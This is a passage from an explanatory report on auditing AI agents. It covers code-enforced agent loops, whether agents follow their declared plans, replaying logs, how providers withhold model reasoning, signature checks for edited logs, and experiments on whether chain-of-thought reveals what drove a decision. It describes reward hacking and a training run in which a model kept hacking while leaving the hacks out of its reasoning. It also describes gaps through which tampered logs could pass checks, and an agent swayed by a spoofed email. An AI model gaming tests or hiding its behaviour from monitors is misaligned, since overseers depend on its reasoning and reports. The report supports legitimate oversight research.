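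Their benchmark results are harder to interpret. On TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent plans trips within a budget and other constraints, 35.56% of the system's plans met every requirement, against 18.00% for ATLAS, the best rival. To find out whether the system won only because its developers had written the rules into it, Qiu and colleagues gave the rivals the same rules as text. The system still scored 37.2, against 24.5 for the best rival. This is the right test, and it suggests that enforcing a rule in code improves results more than giving the rule to a model as text. But the scores in this test are supposed to be averages of two pass rates, and the pass rates in the main results would give about 71 for the system and 64 for ATLAS, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

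They also report that their system broke commonsense rules, such as not visiting a restaurant twice, only 11 times in 1,000 tasks, against 275 for ATLAS. The figure of 11 conflicts with their finding that only 54.44% of the system's plans met all the commonsense rules, which would mean that about 456 plans broke at least one. Their system violated requirements stated by the user, such as a budget, more often than ATLAS did, 336 times against 265. A developer-written program guarantees only the rules its developers include, and Qiu and colleagues had concentrated on the commonsense ones. They expect that extra checks in the code would close this gap.

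*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also puts a program in charge of the loop, but lets the model's answers determine which functions run next. Each call to the model receives the full history of the functions above it and only a one-line summary of any that have finished. The harness keeps the complete history for replay and debugging, although no single call receives all of it. The summaries can lose information, as compaction does, so an auditor has to check which part of the history the model had at each decision.

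Their agent completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of OSWorld, a test of computer use, within 15 steps. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The comparison is not controlled, because the leaderboard figure comes from a different harness and a step may cover more work in one harness than in another.

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) convert a company's written procedure into a program that the model itself carries out. The surrounding software shows the model one part at a time and tracks its position in the program. The software does not stop the model from departing from the program, but the log shows when it does. For example, when a customer applies for a credit card, the program requires the model to check that the username exists and to return the verdict with an excerpt from the tool's result. An auditor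 can see whether the model returned "true" without calling the tool, or submitted the application before finishing the checks.

On 125 banking tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4% with the procedure as ordinary text, 86.4% with the program as text, and 92.8% when the software also guided it through the program. It refused all 86 requests that it should have refused. These figures leave out nine tasks that no earlier system had passed, at least some of them because of faults in the benchmark. Counting those nine as failures lowers the three results to 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%. The guidance harmed weaker models, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from 75.2% to 48.8%. So a design that improves the record can make the agent worse, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues warn that irreversible actions still need a hard block, because a log of the agent's departure from the program comes too late to stop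 them.

### Plans that agents declare and do not follow

Many agents write a plan before they act, but a logged plan is not necessarily a control program. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans. They had three models write plans for household, web and software tasks, then gave each plan back to the model as text while it worked one step at a time in the ReAct style. An automatic checker counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every step the checker could score in the declared order, regardless of how many extra actions it took in between.

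| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs that followed the plan, by model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a simulated home | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 12–25% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% |

The study's summary gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but this omits the lowest result, 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software tasks. On the household tasks, agents followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more.

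The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. On a sample of 100 household runs, the checker's agreement with two human reviewers was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two reviewers agreed with each other at only 0.35. People evidently find it hard to decide whether an agent followed a plan, and a different checker could give quite different percentages. Still, it would be surprising if a better checker found that agents usually keep to long plans.

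An agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan. For example, it may find the object it was looking for in the first cupboard and skip the rest. For an auditor, though, the plan is weak evidence of what happened, and only the logged actions can show which steps the agent took.

Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that enforce the plan by using code to issue its steps in order. This fixes the order, but the agent may still run out of time. On household tasks with plans made of goals and sub-goals, only 30–41% of runs completed every part. The record therefore still has to show which steps the harness issued and which the agent finished.

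### Replaying a run that includes a model

A program that uses only arithmetic and logged tool results gives the same answer each time. If it also calls a model, a rerun may give a different one, because a model can respond differently to the same request. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that deals with this by recording every request to a model or tool together with the response. During a replay, when the program makes a request whose hash matches a stored one, the system returns the stored response instead of sending the request again. A strict mode also catches hidden dependencies. If a step reads the current time, for instance, the replay fails and identifies the event responsible.

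A successful replay of this kind shows that the surrounding code produces the recorded outcome when given the model's recorded answers. It does not show whether those answers were sound or whether the model would give them again.

The replay also needs the intermediate records, organized so that someone can navigate them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies, with a language model as the auditor. When the auditor had all the visible files, arranged by stage and linked together, it found 100% of the requested evidence and could replay all 44 decisions. It found 43.2% with the same files in no order and 27.6% with only the final files, and it could not replay any decisions in either case. The unordered files still contained the information, but the auditor had a limited number of lookups, and a replay counted only if it met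 several conditions together. With more lookups, an auditor might have replayed some decisions from the unordered files.

In *NormCode*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) present a language for agent workflows that is meant to make the model's part of a run easier to isolate. Each step receives only the inputs that the plan names, and the plan marks which steps call a model and which only move data around. An auditor can then see what any step received and suspect only the steps that called a model. They have tested the language on addition in various number bases and on running its own compiler. Both tests show that the language works, but neither involved an auditor looking for a fault.

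### The reason for the code, and whether it ran

A replay cannot show why the model wrote the code it did. In the stock example, the reason is easy to find because the developer's instructions contain the formula. When the instructions leave a choice open, the reason may not be clear from the code. For example, if a program prints the last ten errors from a server's log, the code doesn't show why the model chose ten. The model may have judged older errors irrelevant, or copied a common habit from other code. Its written reasoning might mention the choice, but the auditor would need access to that reasoning and grounds to believe it.

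A logged program also doesn't prove that this program ran. Even if a replay reproduces the logged result, other code could have produced it. For example, when stock and demand are both 42, the correct program and the reversed one both report zero. The auditor can also compare the order and arguments of the tool calls with what the code should have produced, but this would not help in the stock example because both programs make the same two lookups.

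In the hosted versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, the provider runs the code on its own servers, so the customer has to trust that the code in the response is the code that ran. If a company runs the code itself, the component that executes it can record a hash of exactly what it received, which is safer than relying on a copy from the agent. In at least one case, incident investigators found a logged command that differed from the one that ran.

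Formal proofs do not remove this dependence on the harness. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a design in which agents can only propose actions, and a single controller accepts or rejects each one and writes exactly one entry per decision to an append-only log. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Together, the purchases would exceed the budget by $5,000. The controller sees both proposals, so it can accept one, reject the other, and log the rule that the rejected purchase would have broken. Sterling proves that the controller always follows the declared rules and records every decision faithfully. The proofs assume that the harness correctly records outside information, such as the number another organisation assigns to a security flaw. To check that, an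 auditor would have to compare the log with that organisation's records.

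## Provider documentation: what is returned and withheld of a model's reasoning, and why

A model's written reasoning may explain why it wrote a program, but how much of that reasoning a company can store depends on the provider. In the stock example, OpenAI returns the program's code as ordinary text and encrypts any reasoning items it returns with the code. Anthropic and Google also withhold raw reasoning. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies whose models anyone can download and run, return readable reasoning.

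### One response under three settings

Anthropic's API returns reasoning in blocks, each with a text field and an encrypted signature. A setting called "display" controls what goes into the text field. In Anthropic's example, an agent has to find out why a login test fails after an hour and fix the fault. Partway through the run, the model returns three blocks in a row: its reasoning, a progress update and a call to a tool that edits a file. A progress update is a short note to the person watching about what the model has found and what it will do next.

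| Block | "summarized" | "omitted" | "updates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Summary and signature | Signature only | Signature only |
| Progress update | Summary and signature | Signature only | Summary and signature |
| Tool call | Tool name and arguments | Tool name and arguments | Tool name and arguments |

In this example, the progress update reports that the code never refreshes an expired token and that the model is about to add the missing step. Under "omitted", the log contains the edit but no explanation of it. Under "updates", it contains the progress update but not the reasoning that led to it. Under "summarized", both blocks contain text but neither is labeled, so an auditor can't be sure whether a passage comes from the model's reasoning or from a progress update to the user.

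No setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer cannot check this without the original.

A summary is enough for some purposes. When a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the summary in Anthropic's example gives every step, so anyone can check that the answer is 21: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21. A payment that lacked approval is harder to judge from a summary. If one sentence in the raw reasoning noted the missing approval and the summary left it out, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't noticed.

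The default setting is "summarized" on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and "omitted" on newer ones. A company that relies on the default will stop receiving summaries when it upgrades to a newer model, and may not notice until someone needs one. Omitting the summary makes responses start sooner but saves no money, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way.

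### Notes to the user are summaries too

The text of a progress update is a summary, normally a sentence or two long, of a note the model wrote. When the harness sends the block back to continue the run, the model receives the full note, so the user and the model can have different versions of the same message.

*Fable 5 as an agent*, a post by the developer Matrix, describes a small test of this soon after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. The model wrote four short stories as replies to the user, each followed by a trivial tool call. Two came back word for word and two only as summaries. Four trials are too few to show how often replies are summarized, but the result fits Anthropic's current description.

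Suppose an agent warns the user that a command will delete a backup, the summary leaves out the warning, and the user approves the command. The stored summary records what the user read, so it helps show that the user didn't know the backup would be deleted. But because it omits part of what the model wrote, an auditor relying on it might wrongly blame the model for not giving a warning.

### OpenAI and Google

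OpenAI does not return raw reasoning from the models it hosts either. According to OpenAI, a developer can request a summary, but may first have to verify their organisation's identity to get one from the latest models. The summaries are written in the first person. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is a single sentence, but the summary is more than 70 words long and includes the thought that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm. Someone reading this in a log could easily mistake it for the model's own reasoning, so summaries should be labelled as such in logs.

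If OpenAI stores the response, the harness can continue the conversation by sending back only an identifier. If OpenAI does not store it, the response includes the encrypted reasoning by default. A company that logs only identifiers therefore depends on OpenAI to keep the record.

Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to models up to Gemini 3.5, describes similar rules. Each reasoning step has an encrypted signature, and a summary if the developer asks for one. Google charges for the full reasoning, although the API outputs only the summary. Google's cloud documentation is less consistent. It says users of Agent Studio, a web tool for trying out models, can view the "full thinking process", but later describes what they see as summarized. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that text copied from Agent Studio is raw reasoning.

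| Provider | Readable text | Returned by default? | What the harness sends back to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary | Not on newer models | Encrypted signature |
| OpenAI | Summary | No | Encrypted item, or the identifier of a stored response |
| Google | Summary | No | Encrypted signature, or the identifier of a stored interaction |
| Moonshot AI | Reasoning text | Yes | The same readable text |
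| DeepSeek | Reasoning text | Yes | The same readable text |

### Why a reasoning field may be empty

If a log has no readable reasoning for a step, the developer may not have asked for a summary, or the model may not have reasoned at all. Many of Anthropic's models decide whether a request needs reasoning, and return no reasoning block when they skip it. The harness can also cause the gap by switching reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result, because Anthropic's API then turns reasoning off for that request without reporting an error.

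Summaries can also be missing when the developer has asked for them. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff calls missing summaries from o3 "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. Agents always use tools, so the problem affected the runs that auditors most need to explain. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced empty summaries on GPT-5.2 and two versions of GPT-5.4 under one of the summary settings.

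Token counts help separate these cases. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens the model used for reasoning. One of Google's sample responses lists 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 of output. If the reasoning count is well above zero and the summary is empty, the model reasoned and the log lacks the text. Anthropic bills reasoning as part of the output, so an output count much larger than the visible text suggests the same thing. A harness that stores only the text of each response loses these counts.

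### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of such models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest intelligence score, at 46. Tencent's Hy4 scores 35 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33.

According to Moonshot AI's *Use thinking models*, Kimi K3.1 Pro always reasons before it answers and returns its reasoning in a field called "reasoning_content". A single length limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so setting it too low can cut either short.

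DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a guide to the company's V4 models, includes a complete log of a short run. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs the date first and calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. It then works out that tomorrow is 20 April and calls the weather tool. When the user asks the same question about Guangzhou, the model calls only the weather tool, reasoning that today is 19 April and it can skip the date lookup.

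An auditor could see from the tool calls alone that the model did not check the date a second time, but not whether it had overlooked the step. The reasoning explains why the model did not check again and states its assumption, which would be false if the user had asked the second question after midnight. How far an auditor can trust such an explanation depends on whether written reasoning is faithful, which is a separate question.

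An auditor who can read a model's reasoning also needs to know which parts of it were still in the model's input later in the conversation. For requests without tools, DeepSeek's API ignores reasoning from earlier turns, even if the harness sends it back. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* similarly tells developers using these open-weight models to drop earlier reasoning from the input once the model has given a final answer. A harness that keeps only the current input would lose that reasoning, so it has to save a separate copy.

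A customer of a hosted service has to trust that the reasoning field contains the model's exact words. A company that runs the weights on its own machines can record the words as the model produces them. This is the most reliable way to get raw reasoning, but it limits the company to open-weight models.

### How reasoning came to be hidden

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, and showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI said in its announcement that the factors behind this choice included user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor unaltered reasoning.

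By contrast, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and returned readable reasoning through its API. In an early guide, DeepSeek told users they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning, where distilling means using it to train other models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning, except for passages that Anthropic encrypted for safety reasons. The Claude 4 models, released in May, returned summaries instead, as a comparison in AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows. For a time, the older model still returned its full reasoning, according to *Extended thinking*, an Anthropic guide from that period. A company that used both could have full reasoning in one log and summaries in another, in fields with the same name.

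Anthropic and OpenAI have since made their rules stricter. Anthropic made "omitted" the default on newer models, and in 2026 both companies began to restrict how customers could reuse the encrypted reasoning. However, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give raw reasoning to anyone who runs them.

### Preserved thinking

When a harness continues a conversation, it sends back the earlier messages and the encrypted reasoning blocks. On recent models, Anthropic checks that each block returns with the same context that produced it. According to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, the check covers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and all the earlier messages. Anthropic introduced the check to protect against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

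The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of abuse among them.

If the context has changed, the API rejects the request unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the affected blocks and continue. A technical page, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds that the response lists the dropped blocks. Moonshot AI uses the name "Preserved Thinking" differently, to mean sending readable reasoning back to the model so that it can pick up where it left off.

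Anthropic designed the check for continuing conversations, but it could also help an auditor tell whether someone has edited a log. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, advises developers who want to audit transcript edits to turn on the dropping option and log the list of dropped blocks.

Suppose an agent receives a request to pay an invoice, reasons (block A), looks up the invoice, reasons again (block B), makes the payment and reports that it has finished. Someone later edits the stored conversation, and an auditor sends the edited version back to the API.

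| Edited part | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Fails | Fails |
| The amount on the invoice | Passes | Fails |
| The payment confirmation | Passes | Passes |
| The agent's closing message | Passes | Passes |

If A passes and B fails, the change lies somewhere between them. Anthropic would act much like an outside witness to the log, because a company that edits the log cannot make a new signature to match its edited version. But nothing after the last reasoning block has this protection, including the payment confirmation in the example.

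A block can fail the check without any tampering if the harness compacts the conversation, inserts reminders into earlier turns, or changes the tools during a run. To tell these causes from later edits, the auditor needs the exact requests that the harness sent at the time. A log that passes may still contain false information, such as a false invoice amount that the harness gave the model.

Someone could also avoid the check by removing the reasoning blocks from the log. The check runs only as part of a live request, so running it also makes the model generate a new response, which may contain tool calls. The auditor has to make sure the harness doesn't run them.

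OpenAI introduced its own version with GPT-6.2. If someone rewrites an earlier tool result, the API removes the reasoning that follows it and gives "prefix_mismatch" as the reason. Deleting whole items without changing the rest does not by itself trigger the removal, so someone could cut a payment and its result out of the log, and the API might still keep the remaining reasoning. This is a serious gap for an auditor, though not for OpenAI's purpose, which is to prevent distillation.

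### Which accounts can use a reasoning block

On Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a reasoning block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. In any other account, the API drops the block and continues without an error.

An outside auditor therefore cannot run the context check on a copy of the log from a separate account. The company under investigation has to make the requests or give the auditor access to its account. The auditor then depends on the company's cooperation, which weakens the check in the cases where an independent check would be most useful. An auditor who tries the check from an unlinked account and sees the blocks disappear could also mistake the effect of the account rule for tampering.

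OpenAI's API similarly removes reasoning that comes from another organisation. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes reasoning if the request's end-user identifier differs from the one in the original request, or if the original had none and the new request has one. A harness should therefore record which identifier, if any, it sent with each request.

Both companies also restrict which models can read a block. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, cannot read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. If an agent switches models partway through a run, the second model may continue without the first model's reasoning, even though the log contains reasoning blocks from both. Anthropic's list of dropped blocks would show this if the harness kept the list.

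None of these rules gives the auditor access to the reasoning itself. Even the account that owns a block can only send it back for the model to use.

### The customer's objection

McCanna found signatures but no reasoning text in Claude Code's logs, and warns readers to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail. A company can show that it kept an encrypted block, but it cannot read or search the block, or show its contents to a customer who complains. McCanna adds that full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement, though Anthropic's current description of its summaries does not mention one.

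Providers give several reasons for confidentiality, and each meets this objection differently.

### Copying by competitors

Preventing distillation is the reason for withholding reasoning that has the most evidence behind it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic acknowledges that it is normal for a company to distil its own models, but objects to unauthorised copying, partly because a copied model could gain dangerous capabilities without Anthropic's safeguards. OpenAI also describes its rules for removing reasoning as a safeguard against distillation.

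The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. They support the claim that large-scale copying happens, but a count of exchanges does not show how much hidden reasoning would have added to the copies or how well encryption works as a defence. Anthropic's newer models had been returning summaries for months when it published the accusation, so hiding the reasoning had not stopped competitors from copying other outputs, though it may have made the copies less useful.

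A company that audits its own agent doesn't need to copy the model, so it may reasonably feel penalized for other people's misconduct. But the provider can't easily tell honest customers from dishonest ones. The alleged campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and an ordinary business could easily make that many. Letting every customer download raw reasoning would therefore give it to the fraudulent accounts too.

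This is a good argument against giving everyone raw reasoning by default, but a weaker one against giving it to a known auditor for one disputed run, which would reveal very little to a competitor. OpenAI already asks some customers to verify their organisation before receiving summaries, so providers can vary access according to who is asking.

### Private data

Anthropic also notes that reasoning blocks can contain private information that isn't visible to someone inspecting a transcript. Its account limit is partly meant to prevent a shared or leaked transcript from exposing it.

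*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) supports the concern, finding that when reasoning models acted as personal agents, their reasoning often contained sensitive user data. Letting the models reason for longer made them more careful in their answers, but they also disclosed more in their reasoning. An audit of the answers alone would therefore underestimate how much private data the full record holds.

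The customer can reply that most of this data is already in the log. If a user's prompt includes a home address, encrypting the model's reasoning doesn't remove the address from the prompt. Encryption protects more when the reasoning contains something new, such as a guess about the user's health based on several harmless details.

Encryption can also make it harder for a company to protect its users. Suppose a user asks a company to delete an address that appears in the first message of a long run. The company can find and remove the address from the readable messages, but it can't search the encrypted blocks for it. Anthropic's instructions for removing secrets or personal data from a conversation are to delete every reasoning block after their first appearance. In this example, that means deleting all the reasoning in the run, including blocks unrelated to the address. If the blocks were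 readable, the company could delete only the address from its archive, although the edited blocks would no longer work for continuing the conversation.

### Misuse

Anthropic's documentation does not explain which kinds of misuse its reasoning summaries are meant to prevent. However, its 2025 announcement of visible reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet warned that people could study the reasoning to find better ways around the model's safeguards. When a model refuses to reproduce its reasoning in an answer, Anthropic's API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction", so an investigator who asks an agent to explain itself may find only that label in the log.

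In its advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers not to show raw reasoning to end users, because it can contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. OpenAI recommends showing them a summary from a second model that blocks harmful content.

Both of OpenAI's reasons concern what end users see. An auditor hired by the developer can be shown the developer's instructions and can handle passages that would be unsuitable for the public. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss reflects this difference by providing one field for a summary that the user may read and another for the raw reasoning, which OpenAI describes as useful for analysis and safety research. A company can keep the full text for an audit without showing it in the product. OpenAI does not offer this option for the models it hosts.

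### Pressure to make reasoning look good

Another concern is that showing customers the raw reasoning could make it less informative. Some customers would complain about passages that looked rude, confused or alarming, and the provider might then train the model to write more presentable reasoning. The model could learn to leave out the alarming passages without changing the behaviour they described, and anyone who used the reasoning to detect bad behaviour would lose a warning sign.

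OpenAI made part of this argument when it released o1-preview. It wanted to monitor the model's reasoning, so it could not train that reasoning to follow company policy or suit users' preferences, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. Anthropic raised a related possibility when it announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it called this one much more speculative. It suggested that a model might think less predictably or hide some of its thoughts if it learned in training that they would be displayed. These statements explain the companies' choices, but they do not measure how much displaying a model's reasoning changes it.

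Summaries relieve some of the pressure, because a provider can respond to complaints by changing the model that writes the summaries and leaving the reasoning alone. But the danger comes from training on the reasoning, and a provider could show raw reasoning to auditors without training on it. An auditor who reads a stored run months later puts little pressure on the model, unless the provider uses the auditor's findings to train the next model.

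## Experiments on whether written reasoning reveals what drove a decision

An auditor with a model's raw reasoning still has to decide how much to trust it. In the DeepSeek log, the model wrote that it could skip the date lookup because it already knew the date. That may be the real reason, or the model may have skipped the lookup for another reason and written a plausible explanation. Researchers study this by adding something to a model's input that influences its decision, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

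### The hint test

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. They ask again with a hint added, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. Other versions put the hinted answer in a line of metadata or mark it with black squares. If the model still answers B, the researchers discard the case. If it switches to D, the hint is very probably the cause, because they changed nothing else. They then count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the hint in the cases where it switched.

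Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but many claims that written reasoning is unreliable are still based on tests of this kind.

If a hint changed Claude's answer in 100 runs, an auditor reading the reasoning would learn of the hint in 25 of them. A real auditor wouldn't know in advance which runs the hint had affected. Suppose 200 runs include a hint, the hint changes the answer in half of them, and the reasoning never mentions a hint that had no effect. The reasoning would then omit the hint in 175 runs, including 75 in which the hint changed the answer.

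| | Reasoning mentions the hint | Reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Hint changed the answer | 25 | 75 |
| Hint had no effect | 0 | 100 |

Before reading anything, the auditor would put the chance that the hint changed a given answer at 50%. If the auditor then reads the whole reasoning and finds no mention of the hint, that estimate falls only to 75 out of 175, or 43%.

A mention is much better evidence, but it isn't proof, because a model may bring up the professor's opinion only to check an answer it has already reached. If that happened in 10 of the 100 runs where the hint had no effect, the hint would have changed the answer in 25 of the 35 runs that mentioned it, or 71%.

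### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

The hint test counts any reasoning that omits the hint as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that such reasoning may only be incomplete. Written reasoning compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it always leaves something out, but what remains may still be accurate.

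They first reproduced the usual result on three small open-weight models from the Llama and Gemma families. At least 80% of the switches came with reasoning that did not mention the hint, and for the metadata and black-square hints the figure was close to 100%. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful cases.

| Test | What the researchers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with "..." and see whether the answer changes | It changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% |
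| Unlearning | Make the model forget one step of its reasoning, and see whether the answer it gives without reasoning changes | For one Llama model, at least half of the testable cases contained a step that mattered |
| Repeated runs | Sample the same question many times, and see whether any run mentions the hint | With the professor hint, Gemma reached almost 90% within 16 attempts, while the Llama models stayed below 50% |

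The filler test shows that the model depended on its reasoning to reach the answer, but not that the reasoning is a true account of what drove the answer. The professor's opinion could lead a model to favour D, write a poor argument for D, and then rely on that argument for its final answer. The reasoning would pass the filler test and still mislead readers. The filler and unlearning tests also rank the models differently (Gemma did better on the first and worse on the second), so neither can serve as the one correct measure.

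The repeated-runs test needs some arithmetic. Suppose n runs of a question switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k runs, picked from the n, mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 4 runs out of 16 mention the hint, the chance is 25% for one run, 73% for four and 96% for eight.

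The rising scores fit two explanations. Zaman and Srivastava think the model's reasoning reflects the hint in every run but mentions it only in some. The same rise would occur if the reasoning were candid in only a random quarter of runs. They acknowledge this, but argue that random candour should raise scores for every type of hint, whereas the small models' scores barely rose for metadata and black squares. This argument is unconvincing because a hint mentioned once in a thousand runs would score only 1.6% after 16 attempts, which would also look flat. Whichever explanation is right, an auditor has only one logged run and cannot pick the most candid of 16.

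The paper's best evidence comes from swapping reasoning between questions with and without the hint, then measuring the probability the model assigns to the hinted answer in each combination. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Hint in the question? | Reasoning supplied to the model | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Yes | Written without the hint | 30% |
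| No | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 35% |

Adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability by 20 points, the hint's direct effect. Leaving the hint out but supplying the reasoning it produced raises it by 25 points, the indirect effect. The reasoning in the last row never mentions a professor, yet it makes the model more likely to choose the professor's answer even when the question doesn't mention the professor.

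With the professor hint, the indirect effect through the reasoning was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and was not merely an excuse written afterwards. Metadata, which gives the answer away, mostly affected the answer directly, while black squares mostly affected it through the reasoning. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written under a metadata hint pulled the model away from the hinted answer.

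For these results, an automatic judge decided whether each piece of reasoning mentioned the hint. Compared with labels that Zaman and Srivastava assigned by hand, it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. These errors nearly cancel in the totals, since the judge would report about 86 mentions for every 100 real ones, but it was unreliable on individual cases. The researchers therefore repeated the filler and unlearning tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

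### What is left of the original result

Despite this criticism, the percentages from the hint test still measure how often models leave out something that affected them. They don't show that the rest of the reasoning was made up. Researchers' views seem to have shifted in the same direction. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their safety team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful. This is the team's impression of its own influence, so it deserves some skepticism.

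An auditor, though, often wants to know whether the reasoning mentions the input that changed the decision, which is what the hint test measures. Suppose an agent pays an invoice after reading an email that claims to come from the chief executive. In its reasoning, the agent notes that the invoice matches an order and that the supplier is an old one. Both statements may be true and may have contributed to the decision. But if the agent wouldn't have paid without the email and the reasoning leaves it out, the auditor will miss the most important fact about the payment, whether the reasoning is called incomplete or unfaithful.

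The auditor can test for the email's influence without relying on the written reasoning. To do this, the auditor runs the agent several times from the logged input with the email and several times without it, because the model's responses vary. The tools are simulated so that no real payment goes out. If the agent usually pays when the email is included and usually doesn't when it is removed, the email affects the decision. This method only works for causes the auditor thinks to test, and it requires access to the same version of the model.

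### Google's accidental penalty

A model can also learn in training to leave things out of its written reasoning. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut that doesn't do the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures.

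| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that hacking grew by about a quarter, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it fell by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

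In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google regards this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. One small run and one comparison can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. Even under that pressure, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end of the run.

These figures are relevant to one of the providers' arguments for keeping raw reasoning confidential, which is that customers' complaints about it could lead a provider to train the alarming passages away. The penalty in Google's run was accidental, but a provider that deliberately trained for tidier reasoning could get the same result.

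The harm came from training on the reasoning, not from displaying it. Google has committed to avoid training directly against its own monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Long's *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique* gives the general rule, which is to train on the final output and never on the method that people inspect to find out how the model reached it.

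Avoiding training directly against monitors may not be enough to keep reasoning easy to monitor. Zvi thinks that approaches like Google's, which avoid such training but use the monitors' findings to fix weaknesses, have not meaningfully damaged monitoring so far. But he adds that reasoning is getting harder to monitor for other reasons, and suggests that indirect pressure may contribute. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so habits it learns for one could carry over to the other.

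### Less reasoning, and more control over it

For recent models, the most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). In the tests, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint influenced the answer. The score measures how well the monitor recognizes both cases where the behavior occurred and cases where it didn't. When the monitor could read only the task and the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

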